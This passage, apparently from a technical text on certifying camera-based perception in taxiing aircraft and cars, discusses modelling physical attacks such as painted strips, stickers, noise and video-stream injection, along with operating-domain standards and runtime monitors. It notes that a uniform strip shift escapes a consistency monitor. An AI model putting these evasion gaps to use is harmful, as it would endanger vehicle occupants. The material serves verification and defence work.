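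A strip of tape on a runway might do the same, as the painted strip did in Chakraborty and Bansal's simulation. A projector could cast a similar strip of light and move it between pictures, and an intruder in the aircraft's computer could alter the pixels directly.

One response is to include the attack in the model. A rectangular strip takes about six parameters: two for its position and one each for length, width, angle and brightness. These raise the number of inputs from four to ten, so splitting each input's range in half gives 1,024 pieces instead of 16. The generator also has to learn to draw the strip.

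Sometimes the extra parameters make a proof impossible, however much computing power is available. If the eight-pixel model allows a strip up to one pixel wide beside the edge, the image for p = 4 could come from any position between 3 and 4. No network can tell these positions apart, because the image is identical. The controller then has to tolerate an error of a whole pixel width, or the vehicle needs another sensor.

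Modeling a sticker with an arbitrary pattern requires a free input for every pixel it covers, so a sticker of 2 × 2 pixels adds four inputs. A sticker of that size fits into the 8 × 16 runway image in 105 positions. Cai and colleagues needed 51 hours for one pass over the taxiing aircraft's grid, so checking each position in turn would take more than 5,000 hours, even if the four extra inputs added no time.

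If the attacker can change every pixel but only slightly, a noise ball is the better model, and Katz and colleagues list combining it with their generator as future work. Adding the ball widens the bounds. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a linear bound on the estimated offset has 128 coefficients with an average size of 2 metres per unit of brightness. A ball of radius ε = 0.01, about two and a half brightness steps, then widens the bounds on the estimate by 0.01 × 2 × 128 = 2.56 metres in each direction. The ball doesn't cover the sticker, which changes a few pixels by a large amount.

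An intruder who can write any values into the video stream can show the network any image. A proof that covers this attack would have to hold over all of pixel space, which is infeasible for the reasons given earlier. Protection has to come from securing the connection between the camera and the computer.

Statistical bounds offer even less protection against attackers, because the calibration sample contains only errors that occur by chance. An attacker looks for a rare image that causes a large error and then shows it to the network every time.

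### Describing and monitoring the operating conditions

If a proof holds only under certain conditions, someone has to write them down and check that they hold while the vehicle is moving. Engineers call this description an operational design domain. ISO 34503, a 2023 standard for automated driving, divides it into scenery, environmental conditions and dynamic elements such as other traffic. In a 2024 concept paper on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) asks applicants to define operating parameters for both the learned component and the system around it.

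Lists like these help the analyst notice a missing parameter or a range that is too narrow, but they can't establish that the generated images match the real camera's. For example, "rain up to 5 millimetres an hour" covers both a clean lens and one with a drop in the middle of the picture, and a generator may have learned to produce only images from the clean lens.

Mitra and colleagues point out that the conditions also have to be observable. A rain gauge can measure rain, but a car has no access to the true position of the vehicle ahead, which the camera is supposed to estimate. One method they describe starts from a Scenic program that defines the permitted conditions. It learns a monitor that predicts, using only the variables available on board, whether the vehicle is about to leave those conditions.

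The conditions that a program derives from the safety requirement apply to the sequence of estimates. They can also serve as a monitor, since checking them doesn't require the true state. For example, the taxiing aircraft moves at 5 m/s, so its offset can't change by more than 5 metres between pictures taken a second apart. If the estimate jumps from 1 metre to 8 metres, at least one of the two estimates must be wrong by a metre or more. But if a strip shifts every estimate by the same amount, the sequence is still consistent and the monitor raises no alarm.

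A monitor can also test whether the images look unusual. Ward and colleagues built one for a remotely operated, two-armed robot that plugs in cables in a data centre. They trained a world model only on successful runs to predict the next readings from the robot's gripper cameras and joint sensors. The monitor raises an alarm when the model's uncertainty exceeds a threshold set by conformal prediction.

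The monitor recognised 95.1% of the failed runs and raised a false alarm in about 12% of the normal ones. These figures are averages over many choices of calibration data, but they come from only nine failed and seven normal recordings. Ward and colleagues also expect false alarms after harmless changes, such as a new background colour. The monitor is therefore a second learned detector with its own errors, which may coincide with those of the perception network because both depend on the same cameras.

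An alarm also has to come early enough for the car to stop. At 20 m/s, the car travels 10 metres in the half-second that a monitor might take to react, then needs another 25 metres to stop. The monitor therefore has to receive the first suspicious image at least 35 metres from the obstacle. For an aircraft, stopping may be dangerous if another plane is about to land on the same runway.
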